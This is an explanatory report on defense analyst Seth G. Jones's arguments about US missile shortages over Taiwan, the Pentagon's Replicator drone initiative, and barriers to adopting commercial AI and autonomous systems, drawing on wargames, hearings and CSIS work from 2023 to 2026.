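# Seth G. Jones on military AI and autonomous systems in US competition with China

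## Missile shortages and deterrence over Taiwan, 2023–2024

Seth G. Jones is an American defense analyst who runs the defense and security work of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Since 2023 he has argued that the United States builds weapons too slowly to deter China, and he has come to see commercial technology, including artificial intelligence and cheap uncrewed vehicles, as part of the remedy. He came to the subject fairly late, after writing books on al-Qaeda, Afghanistan and insurgency. According to his CSIS biography, he held posts in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and US Special Operations Command, where his work included advising the commander of US special operations forces in Afghanistan, and then directed a defense policy center at RAND, a research institute. He joined CSIS in 2018. When CSIS (2021) put him in charge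 of its International Security Program, it introduced him as an expert on counterterrorism, covert action and irregular warfare, meaning conflict by guerrillas, proxies and other indirect means. He published *The American Edge*, a book on the arms industry, in 2025.

Jones's argument relies on the idea of a defense industrial base, the government bodies and companies that together develop, produce and export a country's weapons. In *America's Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a podcast by Byman, Jones and Patja, Jones includes the State and Commerce departments and the committees of Congress, alongside the Pentagon and manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin. His argument also relies on two kinds of deterrence: deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens severe consequences even if the attack succeeds.

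An autonomous system is a machine, such as a drone or uncrewed boat, that performs some or all of its mission without continuous human control. Many uncrewed machines are not autonomous, since a person steers them throughout. An attritable system is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in combat, and their plans don't depend on its return.

### Counting the missiles

In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, Jones (2023) noted that by late August 2022 the United States had sent Ukraine as many Javelin anti-tank missiles as US factories would make in seven years at the 2022 rate. He supported the aid but worried that a war with China would be fought around an island and use up a different set of weapons. Arms reach Ukraine overland, but a Chinese blockade could stop shipments to Taiwan altogether. Guam is 1,600 miles from Taiwan and Hawaii more than 5,000, so US forces would depend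 on long-range missiles already in the region when fighting began.

Jones took his numbers from a wargame designed by Mark Cancian of CSIS, Matthew Cancian of the Naval War College and Eric Heginbotham of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They ran the game 24 times, simulating a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Two or three players a side moved forces around a map of the western Pacific, while dice, results tables and computer programs determined the outcome of each engagement. *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a set of slides that Jones wrote with both Cancians and other colleagues for the House committee on China, lists what an anti-ship missile had to do in the model: launch and reach the area, get past interceptors and jamming, find the ship, and do enough damage. The designers based the odds at each step on sources such as the record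 of Tomahawk missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

Jones reports that in a typical run the United States fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks. About 450 of them were Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs), which bombers can launch at Chinese ships from beyond the reach of Chinese air defenses. In every run, the United States used up its LRASMs within the first week.

The slides supply enough to work the sum. They assume 440 LRASMs available in the Pacific, all fired in three to seven days. At the slower pace:

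- 440 missiles ÷ 7 days ≈ 63 missiles a day
- 440 missiles ÷ 88 missiles a year = 5 years to replace them

The 88 is the number of LRASMs in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2023. One missile takes nearly two years to build, so a new order would deliver nothing at all for most of that time. To keep up 63 a day for the full three weeks of the game, the United States would need 1,320 missiles, or fifteen years of purchases. (A budget request isn't a factory's limit, and Jones lists the LRASM among the missiles with production capacity to spare. A wartime surge would shorten the five years, though not the wait for the first delivery.)

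The government classifies the actual missile stocks, and public estimates vary widely. Defense Daily put the Navy's LRASMs at about 200 when Jones's report came out, while the slides give a total inventory of 50 for 2024. Either number would run out faster than 440, so the "less than a week" finding still holds. The 5,000 total is less certain. Jones attributes 4,000 of those shots to the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), a related weapon for targets on land. The later slides show 500 of its extended-range version fired over three weeks and none of the basic version, whose range is too short. Cancian and colleagues don't explain this large change. They also expect the extended-range JASSMs to last about 30 days, and ships carrying Tomahawks to stay mostly out of range until the fourth week. The finding that stocks would run out within a week therefore applies only to the LRASM,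 one of several important missiles.

The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* similarly concludes that stocks of critical precision weapons would very likely run out within the first weeks of combat. Confidence in this conclusion is based partly on agreement among earlier wargames and think-tank studies, so the report is not fully independent confirmation.

"Empty bins" would not necessarily mean defeat. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian and Heginbotham report that the United States, Taiwan and Japan beat back the invasion in most scenarios, but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. The missile shortage matters most if China keeps fighting after a failed landing, though losing ships would then hurt even more than losing missiles. According to the slides, replacing 15 large surface warships would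 take 15 years at surge production, though the Navy could partly make up for the losses by keeping old ships in service.

### Why the bins stay empty, and whether Beijing is counting

Jones blames the shortages more on how the US government buys munitions than on the factories. The government is the weapons makers' only domestic customer, and it has bought munitions a year at a time, often cutting them to pay for ships and aircraft. This gives companies little reason to build new production lines. There are also fewer suppliers than before. One firm, Williams International, makes the turbofan engines for most US cruise missiles, and only one foundry can cast some of the large titanium parts. Expanding a factory takes at least 18 to 24 months. Jones recommends multiyear contracts, a reserve of the components that take longest to make, and joint production with allies.

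An obvious objection to building larger weapons stockpiles is the cost. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, warned in 2022 that new weapons plants would create pressure to keep them open forever. In *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, Jones and Palmer (2024) quote him and reply that the government should accept some risk of overbuying because underbuying is more dangerous. The strength of this reply depends on whether larger stockpiles improve deterrence.

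That claim is harder to test than the missile count. For American stockpiles to deter by denial, Chinese leaders have to notice them and take them into account when deciding whether to invade. In a web version of *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict*, Jones (2023) lists six things Beijing would consider, including Taiwan's will to fight, the prospects for peaceful unification and conditions inside China. Munitions bear directly on perhaps two of the six. A later CSIS study, *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition*, repeats the less-than-a-week warning and acknowledges that researchers have not worked out how shortages relate to deterrence theory. China would plausibly be bolder if it could outlast its opponent. But the landing fails in most runs of the CSIS game, and a Chinese planner might give that result more weight than the missile shortages.

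### China on a "wartime footing"

*Empty Bins* is mostly about American factories. In March 2024, Jones and his CSIS colleague Alexander Palmer argued that China's arms industry was moving to a wartime footing, Jones's term for an industry that produces at the rate needed to deter or, if necessary, fight a major war. Jones and Palmer cited US government estimates that China was acquiring advanced weapons five to six times faster than the United States, though their own tally of the two forces is more mixed.

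| Measure (Jones and Palmer) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Defense spending | $292 billion | $877 billion |
| Principal surface warships | 151 | 122 |
| Total displacement of those ships (tons) | 781,850 | 2,026,499 |
| Vertical missile-launch cells at sea | 4,296 | 9,922 |
| Nuclear attack submarines | 6 | 52 |
| Fifth-generation (stealth) aircraft | 200 | 816 |

The US Navy has fewer ships than China's, but they are larger and carry more than twice as many missiles. Jones and Palmer respond that American forces are spread across the world, while China would fight near home, with missiles and aircraft on the mainland supporting its fleet. They worry about the trend. They estimate that China builds more than 100 J-20 stealth fighters a year, compared with 156 American F-35s. Many of those F-35s go to foreign buyers, and the slides put planned US purchases at 78 a year. China's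 output exceeds those purchases, but by far less than five to one.

They also cover China's weaknesses fairly: reliance on imported engines and machine tools, uneven quality, corruption, few useful allies, and no combat experience since its 1979 war with Vietnam.

Jones's *Wall Street Journal* article "Beijing Is on a Wartime Footing" uses a strong phrase for what the evidence shows. Jones told Byman that he doesn't mean Beijing hopes for war. A table by Jones and Palmer puts China's defense spending at 1.6 percent of economic output, less than half the American share, and even the figure of at least 2 percent in their text is low for a war economy. Heath (2024), testifying to a congressional commission on China, cites the article and distinguishes national war preparation from mobilization. Preparation means changing policies and procedures outside the military so that they would support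 combat, while mobilization is far costlier and more disruptive. Jones's evidence of busy shipyards and rising missile output fits a long buildup better than it fits mobilization.

Jones made the case to a wider readership in October 2024 in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "China Is Ready for War", subtitled *And Thanks to a Crumbling Defense Industrial Base, America Is Not*. He argued against two reassuring beliefs in Washington, that a weak economy would force China to restrain its military spending and that its armed forces were overrated. A slide credited to the article pairs the claim that the United States is "losing deterrence" with the widely quoted figure that China has 230 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States.

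The claim that China has about 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States comes from a US Navy intelligence slide that leaked in 2023. *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023) reports that the slide compares about 23.25 million tons of capacity in China with less than 100,000 tons in the United States. These figures measure how much shipping the yards could build, and China's includes tankers and container ships, which make up most of the world's ship orders. Trevithick could not tell how far the American figure included commercial yards. The Navy said the slide was meant to provide context. The ratio does not account for what a warship carries, how long it takes to fit one out, or the yards of South Korea and Japan, the world's second- and third-largest shipbuilders.

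The same slide has better evidence on warships. It projects that China's fleet will grow from 355 ships in 2020 to 475 in 2035, an increase of 120, while the US fleet will grow from 296 to between 305 and 317, an increase of at most 21. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* adds that about 70 percent of Chinese warships were launched after 2010, compared with about 25 percent of American ones. These gaps are large but far smaller than the 230-to-1 ratio, which is best read as a measure of potential. Many Chinese yards build both commercial ships and warships, so in a long war China could shift docks and welders to naval work, while the United States has few to shift.

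### From scarce missiles to cheap drones

Jones hardly discusses AI or autonomy in his work on missile shortages and Taiwan from these years. In *Empty Bins* he spends a couple of sentences on Ukraine's drones and on the loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and underwater vehicles that future wars may bring, and he does not discuss AI. Jones and Palmer mention AI mainly as an investment by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for instance to find American weak points and coordinate fire against them. They call for "high-volume and high-impact systems at affordable costs", but the weapons they name for multiyear contracts are familiar missiles such as Javelin and Harpoon.

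Jones and Palmer come closest to making the case for attritable aircraft when they discuss China. The PLA has been converting some of its retired fighters into drones, which could let it absorb more losses than its factories and pilot schools could otherwise replace. Jones and Palmer call these aircraft unproven.

Still, the missile shortage is a reason to want cheap uncrewed systems, with or without AI. A seven-day stock will last longer if it is bigger, if factories refill it faster, or if sinking each ship takes fewer scarce missiles. Jones's early remedies address the first two. Drones could help with the third, since decoys can draw off a ship's interceptors and scouts can show which ship is worth an LRASM. Drones built from commercial parts also don't depend on the one company that makes cruise-missile engines. Jones and Palmer observe that a missile costing a few million dollars can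 disable a $13 billion aircraft carrier, and anything cheaper that can do part of the missile's job is attractive for the same reason.

Small drones could make up for only part of the missile shortage. The LRASM is valuable for its long range, and a small drone of the kind used against tanks in Ukraine cannot fly from Guam to the Taiwan Strait. The United States would have to place such drones within range before a war or give them more range and a bigger warhead, and those upgrades would push their price back toward that of a missile. China also has advantages of its own, since it dominates the supply chain for advanced batteries and makes commercial drones that Ukraine has bought in large numbers. In August 2023, seven months after *Empty Bins*, the Pentagon nevertheless announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

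## The Replicator initiative and its results, 2023–2026

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, at an industry conference in Washington. She promised thousands of attritable autonomous systems that would be "small, smart, cheap, and many" (TWZ, August 28, 2023). She said China's biggest advantage was mass, which she defined as "more ships, more missiles, more people" (The Japan Times, 2023). Replicator was meant to help offset that advantage within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest.

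The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, led the effort, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). The next edition, *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), explains the military reasoning. A force spread over many cheap machines is harder to destroy than one concentrated in a few ships, and an enemy may have to spend more on each interceptor than the machine is worth. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave Congress an example from Ukraine in his prepared testimony, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023). He wrote that Ukrainian defenders don't shoot at Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones, which cost about $100,000 each, because downing one would use up a scarce surface-to-air missile.

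Hicks also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys things. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, discussed this at a panel a week before the deadline, published as the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). She thought Hicks blamed slow innovation more on the department's culture than on its budget or legal powers. The plan was to make senior leaders deliver one kind of product quickly, then repeat the method with other products.

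### What the Pentagon bought, and with what money

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, described the selection process at an October 2023 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024). Commanders, chiefly those in the Indo-Pacific, named problems they faced, and senior Pentagon groups ranked them. DIU then helped look for machines that could solve the problems and bought them. Clark thought the search for solutions was poorly defined. Kumar told the Brookings Institution panel that, in practice, the military services led the buying, commanders worked out how to use the machines, and the Pentagon's research office ran the testing.

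The team chose both safe and risky systems. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, was a safe choice because it already existed and was being tested in the war in Ukraine, although Kumar recalled that output was still in single digits. The Congressional Research Service also lists Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, the C-100 from Performance Drone Works and, reportedly, Anduril's Dive-LD underwater vehicle. Seven companies supplied software for autonomy and for commanding the machines.

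Robertson (2024), in *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*, reported that the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programs in fiscal year 2023, secured $200 million from Congress for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. Albon (2024), in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*, reported that the 2024 sum was far less than Hicks had predicted that month.

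A billion dollars could plausibly buy "thousands" of drones, though without much to spare. Kumar put the price of American drones at $150,000 to $200,000, and hoped it would fall to between $10,000 and $50,000. At the higher prices:

- $1 billion ÷ $200,000 = 5,000 drones
- $1 billion ÷ $150,000 ≈ 6,700 drones

That leaves nothing for boats, software or testing, and Kumar said software took many of the team's resources.

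Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the hearing, feared that the money for the drones would come from munitions, a worry close to Jones's concerns about missiles. He said that for an 18-month crash program he would rather build more of the missiles the Pacific already needed, starting with the LRASM. At an assumed $3 million per missile, $1 billion would buy about 330 LRASMs, nearly four years of purchases at the rate in the 2023 budget request. Clark was willing to give up a handful of missiles to get the drones started. Scharre wanted the money to come from ground forces and short-range aircraft. Kumar said Replicator drew its first funds from programs that weren't going to spend them that year, but the Congressional Research Service found little public information on what other programs gave up.

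### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

T.S. Allen, the Army officer who directed Replicator's first phase, left the team a couple of months before the Brookings panel. He said that by then it had delivered hundreds of drones to the forces, with thousands more on contract and still coming off the assembly line.

The Congressional Research Service, citing the same panel, later reported that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025. The best-known figure for Replicator's output is therefore Allen's recollection of the total in about June 2025, not an official count at the deadline, and late deliveries may have raised the number. But Allen considered the program a success and had no obvious reason to understate its output, so "hundreds" is probably close to right for the date he left.

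The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, cites a more favorable report from DIU, which said it was on track to deliver the planned quantity by August 2025. Both accounts could be true if deliveries rose sharply over the summer, or if DIU was confident about orders that manufacturers then filled late. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Pentagon has published neither the planned quantity nor a full list of systems. Hicks said it would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". Just after the deadline, DefenseScoop (2025) described the department as secretive about Replicator from the start, and some members of Congress complained that they also struggled to get information.

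Secrecy protects the systems from Chinese countermeasures, but it is hard to reconcile with the program's goal of deterring China. At the hearing, Scharre recommended demonstrating some capabilities and hiding others, since the Chinese military would believe what it saw.

A system can also count as fielded before its problems are fixed or its usefulness in the Pacific is clear. Allen's favorite example was an Army brigade commander who had taken over a unit with no modern drones. Replicator supplied him with Switchblades and reconnaissance drones, and he showed Replicator systems to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Poland. The commander said they had been among his most lethal weapons in exercises, and his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. This is a real improvement for one brigade, but it is little evidence of how useful the systems would be in a conflict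 over Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service still lists the range of the systems chosen for Replicator as an open question for the Pacific.

Allen expects the most important results to be at sea, where Replicator helped the Navy buy uncrewed boats and the software to coordinate them. He predicted that by the late 2020s the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of such boats. He and Kumar both stressed software, and Kumar regretted not thinking about it sooner. She said everyone concentrated on hardware after the announcement. The team later spent about six months just gathering scattered military data into a few places where developers could use it. Kumar also said the difficulty jumps once a group grows beyond about 30 machines, far fewer than Replicator's target.

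### Two forecasts from October 2023

In his written testimony, *House Armed Services Committee*, Clark found little evidence that the Pentagon and industry could field thousands of useful systems in two years. The Pentagon had bought so few uncrewed systems that companies had little reason to expand, and some that did invest had lost money or left the business. He considered it a bigger problem that China could put out targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them, because it would be fighting close to home. An American force that competed only in numbers would always be catching up.

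Clark wanted Replicator to make US forces less predictable instead. He compared a company that tries to automate its warehouse with robots that can do everything a human worker does to one that buys simple robotic carts, leaves the awkward lifting to people and reorganizes the work around what the carts can already do. He recommended the second approach for drones, with most of the effort going into linking different machines to each other and to crewed forces. In written answers after the hearing, he said that an enemy could defeat undersea, surface or small air drones separately, but that together they could slow an invasion fleet and force it to switch on defenses that would reveal its position to long-range missiles. Drones used this way would make scarce missiles more effective but wouldn't replace them.

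Scharre put more value on numbers. He called Replicator necessary because the rising price of each ship and aircraft had left the United States with too few of them for a war with China. He saw the program as a test of whether the Pentagon could buy enough of the right systems fast enough. He warned that officials would add requirements until cheap systems became expensive, and that the program would need senior leaders' personal attention. He also recognized that the program was small. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month, so Replicator's whole two-year target might have lasted Ukraine a few weeks.

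On the public evidence, Clark was right about the schedule. He was also largely right about integration, since Kumar came to regard software as the real challenge, although DIU put more into it than Clark had expected. Replicator's result on Scharre's test is mixed. It missed its quantity target but delivered hundreds of systems in under two years, compared with the 11 years Scharre gave as the average wait for a major weapons program. Allen and Kumar both confirmed Scharre's point about senior leaders, naming their attention as a main limit on running more programs of the same kind. The larger disagreement about whether more drones would by themselves make China less willing to attack is still unresolved, and it would be even if Replicator had met its target.

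### Where Jones stands

Jones's comments on Replicator are hard to find. He has interviewed Hicks, who once ran the CSIS program he took over in 2021, on his CSIS podcast, *The Last Line of Defense*. According to its published description, the episode, *Can America's Industrial Base Handle a Two-Front War?*, is about how industrial production affects US readiness in several regions at once. The description does not mention Replicator, so it is not evidence of what either of them thinks about the initiative's results.

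His wider argument suggests a view of Replicator, though this is inference. Jones and Palmer called for affordable weapons in high volume, which is close to Replicator's purpose. Jones would probably be less happy with the funding, which began with money moved from other programs and continued through annual requests. He blames this year-at-a-time buying for the missile shortages. Replicator also had only 18 to 24 months for the whole job, including choosing the drones, and he had estimated that expanding a munitions factory alone takes at least that long. If drone factories are like missile factories, any system that needed a new production line was likely to be late, which would fit Allen's account of thousands on order and hundreds delivered. Kumar openly accepted this risk, saying that some new firms might not reach hundreds or thousands in the time available but that their new capacity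 would be useful later.

### From Replicator to a drone command

In September 2024, before the first deadline, Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, made defense against small drones the focus of a second phase, Replicator 2. Albon (2024) reported in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* that the department planned to seek money for it in the fiscal 2026 budget. In August 2025 Hegseth moved Replicator 2's resources into a new organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work on drone defense. The Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. As for the first phase, Allen said in August 2025 that the Army and DIU were still working through the brigade's list of faults.

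Hegseth has since reorganized the wider drone effort twice. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, who would report directly to the top of the department. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth wants the command to combine buying with operations so that troops and engineers can keep changing the machines together, which is close to what Clark asked for in 2023.

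The sums requested are now much larger than Replicator's budget. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, puts the fiscal 2027 request for an initiative called Drone Dominance at $53.6 billion, including $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion for defenses against them. Hegseth also wants roughly $50 billion through a separate budget bill, and it is unclear how much the two requests overlap. An Army program announced in December 2025 allots $1 billion, about the same as Replicator's two-year budget, for some 340,000 small drones. At about $2,900 each, these would be short-range drones that could do little across the distances of the Pacific.

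Hegseth said in October 2026 that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones "this year". Under an earlier plan, the Army expected tens of thousands of deliveries in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The two figures may cover different drones, but Replicator's record is a good reason to ask whether such numbers refer to orders or deliveries.

The new command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that sets a January 7 deadline for sending the president a choice of commander and an October 1, 2027, date for the command to begin operating. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", the same reasoning that Hicks's department gave for Replicator. Creating such a command requires legislation. If Congress does not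 act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

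## Why the Pentagon adopts new technology slowly, 2025–2026

Replicator and the planned drone command are both attempts to get around the Pentagon's ordinary buying system. Jones criticizes that system in *The Tech Revolution and Irregular Warfare*, his 2025 CSIS brief, which Nio Advisors supported. He counts cyberattacks, propaganda, economic coercion, covert action and aid to guerrillas as irregular warfare. Jones thinks companies already make much of what soldiers and spies need for this work. He argues that the government fails to use it because its officials avoid risk, its contracts take too long and its leaders understand the technology poorly.

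Jones sees several military uses for AI and autonomous systems. An autonomous submarine could carry supplies into contested waters, and an autonomous truck could carry weapons across dangerous ground, choosing its own route. Robots could clear minefields and bring back the wounded. Swarms of small drones could move through crowded cities, guided by algorithms that process their camera images. AI would also sort intelligence, simulate thousands of ways to carry out a mission before troops set off, and help predict where to strike, which Jones says has already happened to some degree in Ukraine.

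The most contentious use of AI that Jones proposes is propaganda. He wants large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help write and direct messages to people inside China, Russia and Iran, sometimes covertly. He treats as a threat the Chinese military's interest in similar tools, quoting its newspaper *PLA Daily* on how they can produce huge quantities of false news. The campaigns he proposes would stay within US law and "democratic ideals" and focus on real problems such as corruption and youth unemployment. He doesn't explain who would check that a covert, machine-written campaign kept to those limits.

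### Three barriers and their remedies

Jones writes that military and intelligence leaders typically understand commercial technology much better after they retire. He would send more of them on "externships", short placements with companies. The armed services already send people to think tanks and universities but seldom to firms. He also wants to expand programs such as SkillBridge, which lets service members train or intern at private companies during their last 180 days of service, because he sees former officers as useful go-betweens. They may well be, but a retired officer who works for a drone maker is not a neutral source of advice about drones.

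As an example of risk aversion, Jones says government lawyers make it hard for officials to meet companies, sometimes even to attend an informational briefing. He wants agencies to separate what the law requires from outdated policy, and to promote leaders who take calculated risks. He also criticizes risk aversion in covert operations. He contrasts the CIA's support for Poland's Solidarity movement, which he counts as a success, with the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials illegally sold arms to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Jones would be more convincing if he treated company briefings and covert operations separately, because their risks are very different.

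Jones has the most evidence on contracting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 108 weapons programs in 2024 and called the Pentagon "alarmingly slow" to deliver new capabilities. Start-ups suffer most from the delay. They typically raise money every one to two years, but the Pentagon often takes three to five years to buy something, so a start-up may have to raise money two to five times before it wins a real contract. Many run out of money between prototype and contract, a gap people in the business call the "Valley of Death". Other companies stay away because they fear losing their intellectual property. Jones quotes Trae Stephens, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, who complained that the department too often tells firms to "turn over your source code".

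Jones recommends making more use of existing legal shortcuts. Other Transaction Authorities let the Pentagon sign agreements outside most of its usual contracting rules, Rapid Acquisition Authority covers urgent needs, and the Defense Production Act lets the president steer and subsidize private production. Since these powers already exist, the harder problem is getting officials to use them.

Investors have put more money into defense technology without waiting for the Pentagon to change. By Jones's count, venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, made 184 defense technology deals worth $1.9 billion in 2013 and 848 deals worth $40.5 billion in 2021. His figures for 2023 are lower, at 627 deals and $35 billion, although he describes the increase as steady. Yet companies with little or no commercial business held 61 percent of the Pentagon's major programs by value in 2024,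 up from 6 percent at the end of the Cold War. Adding firms whose only commercial work is in aerospace, such as Boeing, raises the share to 86 percent. Major programs are mostly things like submarines and bombers, so these percentages probably understate newer firms' sales of software and small drones.

### The "Last Supper" and *The American Edge*

*The American Edge* gives the longer history. Jones told Byman and colleagues about a dinner in 1993 at which Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, prepared the heads of the arms companies for post–Cold War budget cuts. A slide showed that the Pentagon wanted to cut the number of bomber makers from three to one, helicopter makers from four to two, and shipyards and tactical missile makers from eight to four each. The companies had to work out for themselves which would merge and which would quit. Norman Augustine, head of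 Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper" when a reporter asked him about it.

Boeing then bought Rockwell's aerospace and defense units and merged with McDonnell Douglas, while Raytheon took over Texas Instruments' defense business. About half a dozen prime contractors, the large companies that hold most major weapons contracts, came to dominate the industry. Jones thinks there was a strong case for the mergers, since the government no longer needed so many suppliers. But he objects that medium-sized firms disappeared, which removed much of the competition and led to higher prices and near-monopolies. The loss of competition explains expensive weapons better than slow adoption of AI, because a start-up that runs out of money while waiting for a contract would have the same trouble if there were twelve prime contractors.

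DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of the industry's research during the Cold War, but Jones says its budget later fell. In the 2010s, venture capital filled part of the gap, as did private equity firms, which buy established companies to resell them. According to Jones's brief, these firms averaged 67 defense and intelligence deals a year between 2004 and 2009 and 120 a year between 2015 and 2021.

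As a model for speeding things up, Jones cites Franklin Roosevelt's decision in 1940 to bring in William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to help run war production. Knudsen was there to cut red tape, and Jones stresses that he had White House support. Jones doesn't expect car factories to switch to making weapons again, as they did in the Second World War, because modern fighter aircraft are too complex. He thinks newer companies have a better chance with uncrewed systems.

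He takes a different lesson from the 1970s, in the conclusion he wrote alone for Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), a collection of essays by CSIS scholars. The Soviet Union then had a three-to-one advantage in conventional forces in central Europe. Pentagon officials, Perry among them, paired new sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons with a plan to destroy Soviet reinforcements well behind the front. The technology mattered because they had a specific use for it. (Perry thus helped bring about both the high-tech buildup that Jones admires and the mergers whose effects he regrets.)

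Jones places most of the responsibility on presidents. He told Byman that no president since the Cold War has wanted to use the political capital needed to fix contracting, and that a defense secretary can't do it alone because Congress and the State and Commerce departments are also involved. He wants Congress to loosen "Buy America" rules and the laws that keep American naval ships out of foreign repair yards. He also wants more money for weapons and for training workers. He asks less of companies, mainly that they produce weapons jointly with allied firms.

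Jones's best example of progress came without a push from a president like Roosevelt. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, neither of them a traditional prime contractor, to build its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics went from limited research to a prototype within a year. Replicator, which a deputy secretary backed, also moved faster than usual, though it missed its target. Jones calls such cases bits and pieces of progress and doubts that they will spread unless a president pushes. They suggest that attention from senior officials below the president can speed up individual programs, if not the whole system.

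### The AI share of the defense budget

In *China Is Ready for the Next War. America Is Not*, Quillette's review of the book, the reviewer writes that the Defense Department devoted one-fifth of one percent of its 2024 budget to AI. The reviewer doesn't quote or credit Jones for this figure and gives no source or definition for it, so there is no good reason to cite it as his.

On a budget of roughly $850 billion, the share would come to about $1.7 billion. The spending this covers depends on the definition of AI. A narrow definition would include only projects labeled as AI research or software, while a broad one would add the navigation software in a drone or the target recognition in a missile, which budgets usually include in the price of the weapon. A low share also doesn't prove neglect, because the Pentagon can spend less on inventing AI if private investors pay to develop it. Jones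 wants the government to use this advantage. The reviewer adds that the sum has risen only marginally since 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the $53.6 billion request for Drone Dominance in fiscal 2027, even though Congress may not grant it and much of it would buy airframes, not AI.

### What Ukraine shows about speed

Jones uses Ukraine mostly as evidence of what companies can do in a war. Hours before Russia invaded in 2022, Russian military intelligence released FoxBlade, a program designed to wipe Ukrainian computers. Microsoft's threat intelligence center helped Ukraine identify and remove such malware. In *Sustaining deterrence and building defence industrial resilience* (2025), a podcast interview with ANU National Security College, Jones said Ukraine increasingly uses drones to bring food, fuel and medical supplies to the front because Russia attacks ordinary supply lines. He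 expects a war in the Pacific to force similar improvisation with undersea and surface craft.

Jones's reports on the Russian army cover a different subject, its losses and slow advances in Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia’s Battlefield Woes*, a podcast episode on his 2025 findings, describes Russian forces advancing as slowly as 50 meters a day on some fronts and taking less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory after January 2024, while their total casualties approached one million. In January 2026, Jones and Riley McCabe again described heavy losses for tiny gains. These figures show that attacking now brings very heavy losses, but not how much of those losses comes from Ukraine's quick adaptation and how much from mines, artillery and Russian mistakes.

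People around Jones make the fuller argument about speed. He has interviewed Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, about AI and drones in Ukraine for CSIS's *Is Ukraine Winning?*. Curtis Buzzard, who led the US and NATO commands that support Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there in two years, gives the most developed version. His *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough...* (2026) describes a cycle in which an army observes what works, learns why, adapts its equipment and tactics, and tries the result in training or combat. Buzzard argues that the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage: "Learning velocity is a form of combat power." Ukrainian engineers change drones and software in response to reports from the front, Russia finds countermeasures, and the engineers start again.

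Buying is only one step in that cycle. An army that gets a new drone in six months but takes five years to rewrite its tactics hasn't adapted quickly. Jones makes a similar point about the tank in his conclusion to the Jones and Daniels volume. British engineers built early tanks in the First World War, but German officers used tanks to devastating effect in the Second. He also criticizes people who declare crewed fighters obsolete without explaining how a force made up of drones would beat a particular enemy. This usefully corrects his own brief, which can give the impression that faster contracts are enough.

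### Companies that set their own terms

Jones's three barriers all lie inside the government, but Project Maven, which he described to Byman, doesn't fit that diagnosis well. Google was working on software for the Pentagon that could analyze images and data from drones and potentially help choose targets, including terrorists on the ground. Google employees objected to what they saw as war work and wrote to their chief executive, and the company backed out. Faster contracting wouldn't have changed their minds. Jones's brief lists Google among the technology companies that have since entered the defense market, but a company that has reversed its position once could do so again, perhaps during a war.

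Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, gave a private company influence over where an army could fight. After Russian cyberattacks damaged Ukraine's military communications, Starlink terminals kept its units connected and later helped them carry out precision strikes with drones. But the service was not available everywhere, including in places around the Black Sea. Jones connected this to discussions between Musk and Russian officials about the risk of escalation if Ukraine struck targets such as Crimea.

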